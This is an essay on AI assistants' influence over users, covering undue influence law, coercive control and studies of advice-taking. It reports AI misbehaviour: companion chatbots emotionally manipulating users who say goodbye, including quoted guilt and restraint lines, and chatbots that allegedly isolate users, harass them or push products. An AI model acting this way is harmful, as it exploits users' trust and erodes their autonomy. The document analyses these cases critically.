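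Most of the English results fit either theory, because a court that favours Bigwood's view can say that a trusted person acts improperly just by keeping a huge gift without making sure the giver had advice. The neighbour in *Hammond* knew the man relied on her and that he was giving her nearly all his money. The difference between the theories is clearer with an AI assistant, because a user can depend on it heavily while nobody who runs it knows she exists.

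### Whether an assistant can be the influencer

Lord Nicholls described the doctrine's purpose as preventing abuse of the influence of "one person over another", and an AI assistant is not a person in law. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) accept that AI services can add expertise and personalisation to a person's own capacity to decide, but point out that the same features raise concerns about undue influence. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined.

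If undue influence requires a guilty conscience, a system that is not sentient cannot exert it. But if humans define what the system is for, a court can examine whether they have used it to take advantage of users. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, made a related proposal in 2024. They argued that because AI systems have no intentions, courts should judge the people and companies that use them by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care.

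The assistant's lack of legal personality matters less here than in a claim for damages. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that a draft statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose views do not bind courts, started from the premise that an AI system cannot be liable in English law. But to recover her money, Mara would sue whoever received it, not the assistant. The court would have to decide whether an assistant's influence can make her consent defective, and whether the recipient should bear the consequences.

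The provider would be the easiest recipient to sue. Companies act through others, and Lloyds Bank influenced Bundy through an assistant manager who had met him and knew how much he relied on the bank. But an AI company may have no employee who knows anything about Mara, so a court would have to decide whether information in the assistant's memory counts as the company's knowledge. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, where trading programs had made contracts at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer had known and believed when he wrote the program. Under that approach, a court would find that an AI company's engineers knew many users would trust the assistant but knew nothing about any particular user.

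General knowledge of a risk can sometimes be enough to require precautions. Under *Etridge*, a bank must take them whenever someone guarantees another person's debts in a non-commercial relationship, even if it suspects nothing about the particular couple, because it knows that such transactions carry a risk of undue influence. Wilberforce Chambers' *Supreme Court hands down judgment in Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025) describes a more recent case about when a bank must take these steps. A bank that fails to take them when required can lose the mortgage. A court could reason in the same way about a company that sells financial products through an assistant it knows people confide in. This would extend the law considerably, since the banking rule concerns guarantees, which usually bring the guarantor no direct benefit.

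The impaired-consent view does not need this reasoning about knowledge, but it is hard to limit. If dependence on a machine can make a gift reversible, perhaps dependence on a horoscope or a self-help book can too, and no court is likely to accept that. The best reply is that a book gives every reader the same text, while an assistant answers the particular user, remembers what she said and adapts to her. This makes her relationship with the assistant more like the relationships of trust in which courts have already found undue influence, though how much more is partly a factual question about how users come to treat assistants.

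### Mara's purchase, her gift and her break-up

Suppose that in week six the assistant recommends that Mara put all £40,000 into a five-year savings plan that the assistant's provider sells and that carries a heavy charge for early withdrawal. She would have to prove that she trusted the assistant, and the transcripts would help. The plan also calls for explanation, since she is thinking of moving out and will need a deposit. A plan with easy access and normal fees would not need explaining. The provider would then have to show that she decided freely, perhaps with evidence that she discussed the plan with a human adviser or compared it with others.

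If it could not, both theories would favour her. She had come to depend on the assistant's judgement, and the company profited from the trust its product had created. If the company had tuned the assistant to recommend its own plans, the wrongful purpose would be the company's. On an objective standard, selling through the assistant without any safeguard might be enough. Neither argument would require showing that the assistant wanted to sell her anything. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would go further and impose fiduciary duties on the company within the role its system had taken on.

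Mara's position is weaker if an outside company sells the plan and pays the provider a commission. Courts traditionally let a claimant out of such a contract only if the other party knew about the influence. The exception in *Etridge* covers guarantees and similar security for someone else's debts, which Mara has not given. She would do better to argue that the provider was acting as the seller's agent. The seller would reply that paying for recommendations is ordinary business practice. Contract law generally permits influence through marketing, but Tjong Tjin Tai, in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, finds hardly any theoretical discussion of why it does or where the limits lie. Faraoni, in *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, examines whether a contract signed under manipulation by AI is valid in England, where the EU's ban on such manipulation does not apply.

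Now suppose Mara gives £30,000 of her savings to an animal charity. She mentioned the idea once. The assistant, which had been describing her as someone who puts others first, then encouraged it for several weeks. The charity doesn't know about this encouragement, and the provider makes no money from the gift. The gift calls for explanation because it takes three quarters of her savings when she may need them.

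If a human adviser had unduly influenced her, the charity's innocence would not protect it. In *Bridgeman v Green* (1757), a servant obtained money from his employer and passed some of it to relatives and others. The judge held that even innocent recipients could not keep it, because they had paid nothing for it. Money given to a stranger is therefore easier to recover than money paid to one for a purchase, at least until the recipient has spent it in good faith.

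If the adviser is an AI assistant, the two theories give different answers. On Bigwood's view the gift probably stands, because neither the provider nor the charity has exploited Mara. On Birks and Chin's view she can recover the money if she had become so dependent on the assistant that the judgement was not really hers. An English court would probably not order repayment today, given how often *Etridge* refers to misuse and to the conduct of persons. An Australian court might find the decision harder. Mara would also have to act promptly once the influence had ended, and it is unclear when that would be, since she still consults the assistant every evening.

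She might do better under the doctrine of mistake. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a person can recover a gift made because of a sufficiently serious mistake, even if nobody else was at fault. If the assistant had told her, wrongly, that the charity would close within days without her money, she would have a reasonable case. If it had only persuaded her that giving was in her nature, she would find it difficult to identify a mistake, because regretting a gift does not count as one.

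In the original story, Mara ends her relationship rather than buying a plan or giving something away, and the doctrine is almost no use to her. Courts use it to undo transactions, and a break-up is not a transaction. No judge would order her to go back, and few people would want judges to have that power. The doctrine could apply only to the arrangements around the break-up. If Mara followed the assistant's suggestion and signed over her share of a jointly owned flat to her partner, she could in theory challenge the transfer, but she would face all the same difficulties as with the gift to charity.

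English courts sometimes consider undue influence over personal decisions. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman who had been in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that the mother's influence had made the refusal invalid, so the doctors could treat her. The court had to decide because the doctors needed to know whether her refusal bound them, whereas Mara can pack a bag without anyone needing her valid consent.

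Judges can also make orders to protect adults who have mental capacity but cannot choose freely because of coercion or undue influence. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2012, in a case about elderly parents whose son was allegedly controlling them. Such orders restrain the person exerting the influence so the victim can decide for herself. It is hard to see what a court would order for Mara, who can close the conversation whenever she likes.

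A claim for damages would not easily fill the gap either. *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026) summarises the final version of the Taskforce's statement, published in July 2026, which concludes that businesses are likely to be liable if their chatbots harm consumers by giving them false information. App developers may also be liable if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without careful controls on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Mara is an adult, and none of the answers she received was obviously false. 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* lists subjects including negligence, deceit and defamation, but not undue influence.

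*UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, a legal analysis in Tech Policy Press, found significant gaps in all four situations it examined. In one, an AI companion gradually reinforces a user's political outlook until their beliefs become more intolerant. Mara's case is similar because her thinking changed over many conversations, and no single event gives a lawyer anything to challenge. Her partner has no claim either, although he may have lost more than she has. English law once allowed a husband to sue someone who had persuaded his wife to leave him, but Parliament abolished that claim in 1970.

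## Coercive control and how far the comparison holds

A claim of undue influence concerns how one gift or contract came about. Coercive control is a sustained pattern of behaviour that takes away a person's freedom of action by isolating, monitoring, regulating and intimidating them, so it might seem a better fit for ten weeks of conversation. The American sociologist Evan Stark developed the concept in a 2007 book about men who abuse their partners, at a time when police and courts were dealing with each assault separately. *Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019) cites a study of policing in Northumberland in which a man was no more likely to face criminal sanctions after his fiftieth offence than after his first.

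### What the term covers

Stark defined coercion as the use of force or threats to make someone do something or stop doing it. He defined control as "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". A man might take his partner's wages, drive away her friends and set rules for how she cleans the kitchen. Stark argued that coercion and control together leave her in a "condition of unfreedom". Veteran Feminists of America's *Evan Stark Obit* (2024) quotes his view that abusers rely mainly on the "micro-regulation of everyday behaviors", such as how women dress, cook and socialise.

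Most cases of coercive control include violence, but the control can continue after the violence stops. In a Finnish survey that Stark and Hester cite, older women whose partners had not assaulted them for an average of ten years reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners were still violent. An assistant's inability to hit anyone therefore doesn't rule out the comparison.

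Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors must prove four things:

1. The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way towards the victim.
2. The two were personally connected at the time, for example as spouses, partners, former partners or relatives.
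3. The behaviour had a serious effect. Either the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or she suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed her usual day-to-day activities.
4. The defendant knew or ought to have known that it would have this effect, judged by what a reasonable person with the same information would know.

A defendant can argue that he believed he was acting in the victim's best interests and that his behaviour was reasonable, but not if that behaviour made her fear violence.

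An AI assistant cannot commit this offence, because neither it nor the company behind it is anyone's spouse or relative. Mara's case would also fail the serious effect requirement, because the assistant has not caused her fear or distress. The knowledge requirement might be easier to meet, because the assistant has weeks of messages in its memory. The comparison is therefore useful only for asking whether an assistant can cause similar harm.

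### Disputes about the concept

*The Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon, 2019) cites a review that found 22 ways of defining and measuring coercive control. The review identified some agreement on three features, all absent from Mara's conversations: the abuser intends to control the victim, the victim experiences the behaviour as negative, and a credible threat backs it up.

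Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon also warn of "coercive control creep", in which people use the term as if its meaning were settled. Partners restrict each other in ordinary relationships too. All 22 divorced women in one study described control in their marriages. Some had accepted limits for the sake of the marriage or the children, while others had husbands who used the same social expectations to trap them. Outsiders find it hard to tell these situations apart, especially when an abuser can enforce a rule with a look that only his partner understands.

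Another objection is that the criminal law overrides women's own judgement. Some women choose to live with constraint, and a court that labels the relationship coercive replaces their view of it with its own. The judgement of people who use AI assistants could be overridden in the same way. Mara would probably resent being told that her assistant was controlling her, and her objection would deserve some weight.

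Critics also doubt that the offence helps many victims. Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon's *Why Criminalise Coercive Control?* (2021) reports 308 convictions in 2018 where it was the principal offence, although an estimated 2.4 million people experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2019. Stark reviewed 18 early prosecutions and concluded that courts were applying the law correctly to long histories of abuse. Looser wording could make things worse. *Coercive Control*, by The Advocates for Human Rights, warns that laws against "psychological violence" have led to the arrest of victims.

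### Isolation, regulation, monitoring and intimidation

Most of the relevant evidence concerns companion chatbots, which companies such as Replika and Character.AI offer as friends or romantic partners. Researchers who study these chatbots have started to draw on work about abusive relationships. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of relational risks in AI companionship, for example, cites research on psychological abuse between partners.

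The most serious claims about isolation are allegations in lawsuits. Adam Raine, a high school student, killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in 2025. According to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, they allege that ChatGPT's emotionally responsive design encouraged his dependence. Their complaint also alleges that when Adam mentioned feeling close to his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the side Adam had let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a Texas case filed in 2024, parents who had limited their autistic 17-year-old son's screen time alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had told him it was not surprised when children killed their parents.

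In a complaint, plaintiffs quote the passages that help their case. Even a full transcript might not show whether a chatbot drew a teenager away from his family or whether he turned to it because he had already withdrawn. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* describes companions that relentlessly criticise users and try to isolate them from other people. Developers design some companions to do this, and others start doing it over time. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) treats the jealous companion mainly as a hypothesis to test.

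Comparable reports about general-purpose assistants are rare. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times journalist that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. A milder kind of isolation could happen without any such message. Mara's assistant never criticised her sister, but Mara calls her sister less often. Researchers have begun to measure whether using AI changes how comfortable people feel asking others for advice.

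There seems to be no evidence that assistants impose rules on users' daily lives. An abuser decides what his partner may wear and punishes her if she disobeys. An assistant may suggest an outfit, but the user can ignore the suggestion without being punished.

On monitoring, Huntington points out that people tell AI companions their most intimate secrets and that technology companies can and do sell such information. This is a serious privacy problem, but monitoring in coercive control is also meant to catch disobedience. There is no sign that assistants use what they store about users for that purpose, though another person could.

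There is evidence of companion chatbots intimidating users. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts that Replika users had posted on Reddit and identified six categories of harmful behaviour, including verbal abuse and hate. People tend to post striking conversations, so the excerpts cannot show how common abuse is. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes a study of Replika reviews in which users reported sexual harassment that continued after they wrote "no" or "please stop". Such messages can frighten or distress someone, but the chatbot usually cannot carry out a threat.

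### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Barriers to leaving have the best experimental evidence of any component. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. The share of conversations containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% across three collections, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A company can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave and respond before the user goes.

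The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, with a language model playing the user. It exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They repeated this 200 times per app and found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so companion apps can evidently work without it. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31%.

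In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. They then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could end the conversation with a button or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

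| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
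| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Enjoyment did not explain the effect, and neither did guilt, even when the chatbot begged them to stay. Curiosity explained much of the response to "one more thing", while anger led people to send extra messages without staying longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written back. About 75% of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST".

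These delays are short. The most effective reply delayed people by about a minute and a half, and they wrote 17 words on average in that time. People who hear "one more thing" are likely to ask what it is, so politeness may explain some of the effect. That reply also made people no more inclined to leave the app, so a company could use it without losing many customers.

In another experiment, the effect was the same after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The tactic evidently doesn't need a long relationship, but this doesn't show how a plea affects someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year. Guilt may matter more for such users. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting a companion, and companions that described themselves as hurt or afraid. De Freitas and colleagues excluded general-purpose assistants, so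 their results do not show that ChatGPT or Claude treats users this way.

### A user who cannot get through the day without it

Unlike an abuser, the typical assistant makes no threats and has no wish to dominate, although the company behind it may profit when people keep talking. The user can also close the app without the assistant pursuing them, whereas over 90% of women who had left abusive men experienced further abuse, according to research that Stark and Hester quote.

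Suppose a woman called Priya says she cannot get through the day without her assistant. She asks it what to eat, how to answer her manager and whether a friend's message was unkind. When the service fails one afternoon, she cancels her plans because she can't decide what to do. Priya can close the app, but telling her so would not help her much.

Some people do describe themselves in similar terms. The psychologist Guy Hochman, quoted by TimesLIVE (2025), uses "dependency anxiety" for the feeling that one can no longer make decisions without AI. In his small study, moderate users were less anxious than people who used AI very little or very heavily. This could be partly because anxious people use AI more.

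For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI as young adults. Participants compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit and became less interested in human partners. Yet six of the 16 had ended theirs, and participants also reported better wellbeing and more confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well.

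Priya's difficulty is real, but it is closer to dependence than to coercive control. She stays because deciding alone has become hard and unpleasant, whereas a controlled woman stays because someone will punish her for leaving or has taken away the means to go. Priya's situation would move closer to control if the company deliberately made it harder to leave, perhaps by having the assistant plead with her or by refusing to let her take years of stored history to another service. Even without that, the company might be at fault for encouraging a habit it knew she could not easily break.

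### Control that the user asks for

Some users invite an assistant to control them. They might ask it to set their bedtime, approve their purchases or forbid them to text an ex, and a few treat it as an authority whose permission they need. Someone who saw only the assistant's commands might mistake this for an abusive relationship.

Such requests can serve a person's own aims. Knox and colleagues contrast giving a smoker the cigarette she wants now with supporting her wish to quit. If Priya decides on Sunday not to message her ex, an assistant that holds her to it on Friday night may serve her better than one that immediately helps her write the message. But a controlling husband also claims to know what his wife really wants. The assistant would have to give Priya's Sunday instruction more weight than her Friday one, and she might have changed her mind for good reasons.

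It helps if the user sets the rule herself and knows how to cancel it. For example, she could decide in advance that cancelling takes one day, so that she can't cancel on impulse but never needs the assistant's agreement. The rule should also apply only to the area she chose, so an assistant asked to help with her bedtime should not judge her friends. A chatbot that ignores "please stop", as Replika reportedly did, is unfit to enforce such a rule, even at the user's request.

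### When a person does the controlling

The concept of coercive control fits easily when one person uses an assistant to control another. In *Chapter One*, a survivor of abuse writing as jessmaeve describes how a partner's use of AI began as "analysis" of their relationship, and how transcripts and prompts turned suspicion into a script for control. As a single account, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

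Suppose Mara's partner asks an assistant to explain gently why she should share her location. Later he uploads her messages and asks it to find inconsistencies, then asks for a household budget that gives her a small allowance. Each answer might look like reasonable relationship advice. If the pattern causes Mara serious distress that disrupts her daily life, and he ought to know that it will, he may be committing the section 76 offence. The assistant makes the controlling behaviour easier by supplying calm, persuasive wording whenever he asks.

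*Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI responds to coercive control against women across languages, points out that partners usually present a demand for someone's location as love, worry or protection, which makes the control harder to recognise. An assistant given only the partner's account may therefore help him restrict a woman who never sees the conversation. Concerns about sycophancy usually focus on harm to the user, but in this case agreeing with the user harms someone else.

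Mara's transcripts create another risk. If her partner can open her phone, he can read what she thinks of him, where she plans to live and how much she has saved. He doesn't need surveillance software, because he already has the access of someone she trusts.

### What family law could contribute

Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, proposes that lawmakers borrow from family law when they regulate AI companions. She argues that users experience the relationship as real and become attached, which makes them vulnerable. Family law already supports beneficial relationships and limits the damage from abusive or neglectful ones, and she argues that the state has the same interests in relationships with AI companions. She accepts that these relationships are not reciprocal and does not want the law to treat chatbots like spouses.

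Family law also intervenes when a large imbalance of power makes harm more likely. Huntington sees the company as the powerful party, because users who feel attached to a chatbot are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". She wants regulators to ask whether users can detach, whether companies make clear that the empathy is simulated, and whether safeguards exist against over-reliance and coercive intimacy. She also suggests some form of gatekeeping for therapy chatbots, since human therapists need licences. She argues that telling users they are talking to a machine is not enough, because people become attached anyway.

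Huntington's test of whether users can detach is the most practical of these ideas, because regulators could repeat the farewell audit on any product. "Coercive intimacy" would be harder to define, since lawyers still disagree about which human relationships are coercive. Rules for adults would also face the objection that the state is overriding their choices, and she expects lawmakers to accept protections for minors more readily.

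The proposal fits companions better than it fits Mara's assistant. Hers might say a polite goodbye every evening, never claim to love her and let her delete everything, yet she could still follow its advice on every important decision. In a later essay, *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, Huntington (2026) asks whether people should be able to appoint an AI companion as their health care proxy, to make medical decisions for them when they no longer can. Such an appointment would openly transfer the decisions, whereas Mara has never said, even to herself, that she wants the assistant to decide for her.

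## How people weigh, follow and come to depend on advice

Mara never asked the assistant to decide for her, but it may still have had a large share in what she decided. When a decision is a number, psychologists have a standard way of measuring that share. A participant makes a first estimate, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and makes a final one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

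weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose Mara plans to invest £4,000 of her savings, the assistant suggests £10,000 and she settles on £8,500. She raised her figure by £4,500 of the suggested £6,000, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.75. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had followed it completely.

### How people use advice from other people

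Most people in these experiments move less than Mara did. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. At that weight, Mara would have invested £6,340. The true average may be a little lower, because the paper's checks suggested that studies finding low weights were less likely to be published. The average also doesn't describe how many individuals respond, since people often keep their own figure or adopt the adviser's outright instead of moving part of the way.

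Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting, and it usually makes people's judgements less accurate. If two cities are 300 miles apart and one person guesses 260 while another guesses 330, the average of 295 is better than either guess. Independent errors often cancel, so moving halfway towards an equally good adviser's estimate is a sensible rule. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that participants trusted their own judgement too much even when they received feedback after every answer, and missed an average of 13% in accuracy gains.

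There are several explanations for why people discount advice, and more than one may be right. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two: people stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with low trust in the advice. In *Receiving other people's advice*, more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and everyone gave it less weight the further it was from their own opinion.

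An AI assistant weakens some of these defences. It explains its reasons at length, so the user knows both sides of the argument, not just her own. If it has learned what Mara thinks, it can also avoid advice so far from her view that she would dismiss it. It sounds equally expert about pensions and marriages, whether or not it is, and this probably adds to its influence. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be good, as with experts, compared with 37% when the description was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor advice.

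People take advice for reasons besides accuracy. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained participants to different levels on a judgement task and then offered them advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a way to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

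Sharing responsibility can also reduce regret. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who documents that colleagues confirmed her diagnosis, which protects her from self-reproach and a malpractice claim. According to *Conformity to the descriptive norms*, Steffel and Williams found that people felt less regret after delegating a decision, even when the outcome was the same and the person they delegated to was inexperienced. If so, an assistant might relieve some of Mara's burden in leaving her partner even if its advice were no better than her own judgement.

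People also avoid asking for advice when they fear looking incompetent, according to *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023). In one experiment in the review, participants said they would choose advisers mainly for competence but were more likely to go to those who had expressed positive feelings towards them. Users don't have to worry about what an AI assistant will think of them, and the assistant is nearly always warm.

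### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For a long time, researchers thought people would resist advice from machines. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical formulas often predict at least as well as clinicians, but many professionals still preferred their own judgement. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They called this "algorithm aversion". People seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

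In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". The effect was weaker among experts and when people were choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Other experiments that year suggested that people trust algorithms less on matters they consider subjective, such as whom to date.

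The older systems mostly produced a number or a recommendation without a conversation, so that last finding may not mean that people should be wary of asking a current assistant about a marriage. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with highly rated replies on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters, who included teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, did not know which answers came from a model. They ranked both models above the top human reply, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. They preferred the models' answers even though they were more likely to identify them as AI-generated. The raters were judging advice for strangers, so their rankings do not show whether anyone would have been better off following it.

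People do not accept everything a model tells them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people often adopted moral advice from AI, but rarely when it was badly justified. This is somewhat reassuring, but assistants can usually produce a justification that sounds good.

### Decisions without a number

The formula does not work well for Mara's decision to leave. There is no option between staying and leaving, so she can only score 0 or 1. Researchers could ask her how likely she is to leave, from 0 to 100, before and after she gets advice. The formula would then be usable, but it would still miss much of the assistant's influence.

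One difficulty is obtaining an independent first estimate. People often ask an assistant because they haven't formed a view, and Kämmer and colleagues report that participants who had not made an initial estimate ended up closer to their adviser's estimate. If Mara gave a figure in week eight, it would already reflect seven weeks of earlier conversations, so an experimenter who started measuring then would mistake the assistant's past influence for Mara's own opinion.

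The formula also fails when the adviser agrees with the person. If Mara plans to invest £4,000 and the assistant also suggests £4,000, the formula divides zero by zero. She may become much more certain and stop looking for other opinions, even though her figure hasn't changed. The measure therefore cannot detect the influence of an adviser who tells people what they already think. It also does not capture an assistant's effect on which options she considers or how she describes herself.

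People probably discount advice less on personal questions than on factual ones, such as the distance between two cities. Bailey and colleagues found that when an adviser was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Kämmer and colleagues also found weaker evidence of discounting when participants chose between options. Still, these tasks are very different from personal decisions such as those about a marriage. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that most such studies do not involve advice in the ordinary sense, because nobody offered the opinions to help someone decide.

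A high weight also does not show that the influence was undue. A patient who adopts her doctor's estimate of a dose has a weight of 1 and has probably done the right thing. The weight measures how far someone moved toward the advice, which is useful for comparing advisers. Whether the person should have moved depends on the quality of the advice and on whose question it was to answer.

### What people do after a conversation with an assistant

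Because of these limits, researchers have begun to ask what people do after getting advice. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. She argues that automated tests cannot measure this because it depends on the user, the context and the length of the interaction, so her team runs randomised trials with people.

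One of these trials, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), dealt directly with personal advice. It recruited 2,302 people who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem in their chosen area, and the model's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete advice, and included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

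| Group or type of advice | Share who said they followed it |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation about hobbies | 59.5% |
| Conversation about a personal problem | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, model without personal data | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, model with personal data | 77.7% |
| Very severe problems | 62% |
| High-stakes advice | Over 60% |

Of the three variations, only personal data reliably changed how many people followed the advice. The effect was small, but Luettgau and colleagues suggest that it could be larger in ordinary use, because the model had only one set of questionnaire answers, while a commercial assistant may have access to months of conversations.

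They also conclude that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes, which would be worrying if true. A language model rated the stakes by how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People followed higher-stakes advice slightly less often, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Few conversations produced very high-stakes advice, and most participants raised fairly minor problems. The trial shows that many people act on advice about serious matters, but it is weaker evidence that they are no more careful with that advice than with advice about minor ones.

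People were most likely to follow advice on problems of intermediate severity and least likely on the most severe. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed it more often. People who found the advice surprising also followed it more often, which suggests the assistant was doing more than approving their existing plans, although the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was.

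### Well-being after the advice

Participants gained little more from discussing a problem than from discussing a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues combined answers to questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People whose model had their personal data scored slightly higher than those whose model did not, but no higher than the hobby group.

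Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This was just as true in the hobby group, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who follows through on things. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group developed clinically significant symptoms of anxiety or depression, or got noticeably worse, with no clear difference between groups.

The comparison was with another pleasant conversation with GPT-4o, not with a friend, a therapist or no conversation. Advice can also be useful without improving general well-being. For example, learning how to ask for a pay rise may help someone without improving their score on a sleep questionnaire three weeks later.

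The trial was safer than ordinary use because a filter checked every message and made the model try again if its advice seemed harmful. The researchers estimated that without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The professionals who rated examples to train the filter had only slight to fair agreement about what was harmful.

### Self-report and a single session

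The 75.6% figure is self-reported, and participants may have misremembered what they did or wanted to please the researchers. "Following advice" is also ambiguous. Someone who already planned to see a doctor and went after the assistant recommended it could truthfully say she followed its advice, although under Gausen's definition the assistant might not have influenced her.

The hobby group offers a limited comparison. Nearly 60% of them also said they had followed advice, so some of the agreement occurs whenever people talk to a chatbot and researchers later ask about it. But subtracting 59.5 from 75.6 does not give the percentage of people the assistant influenced, because the hobby group received real advice too. In a better test, researchers would ask people beforehand what they intended to do, give advice to only some of them, and then find out what they did from records or someone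 who knows them.

Luettgau and colleagues found no sign of algorithm aversion, but their study had no group that received the same advice from a human, so it could not measure aversion properly. Participants also had only one conversation, after a warning to treat the advice with caution, which is unlike relying on a main adviser. If a single conversation leads many people to act, repeated conversations might have more effect, but they would also give people more chances to notice bad advice.

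### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied repeated use. Over five days, 992 participants talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on set topics such as boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the model. One remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long survey, and one had no personal information.

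Participants felt closer to the model over the week and rated it as more competent and useful. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, starting from roughly four. All of these ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated exposure seemed to matter more than personalisation. By the end of the week, all groups also found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots.

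Personalisation had some effects. People told the version with memory more about themselves as the week went on, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. On the first day, both personalised groups were less receptive to advice than the group without personalisation, which seems to contradict the UK trial. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that seems to know too much too soon can feel intrusive. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, and they acknowledge that its instructions on how to personalise may explain the difference. Receptiveness rose in all groups after that day.

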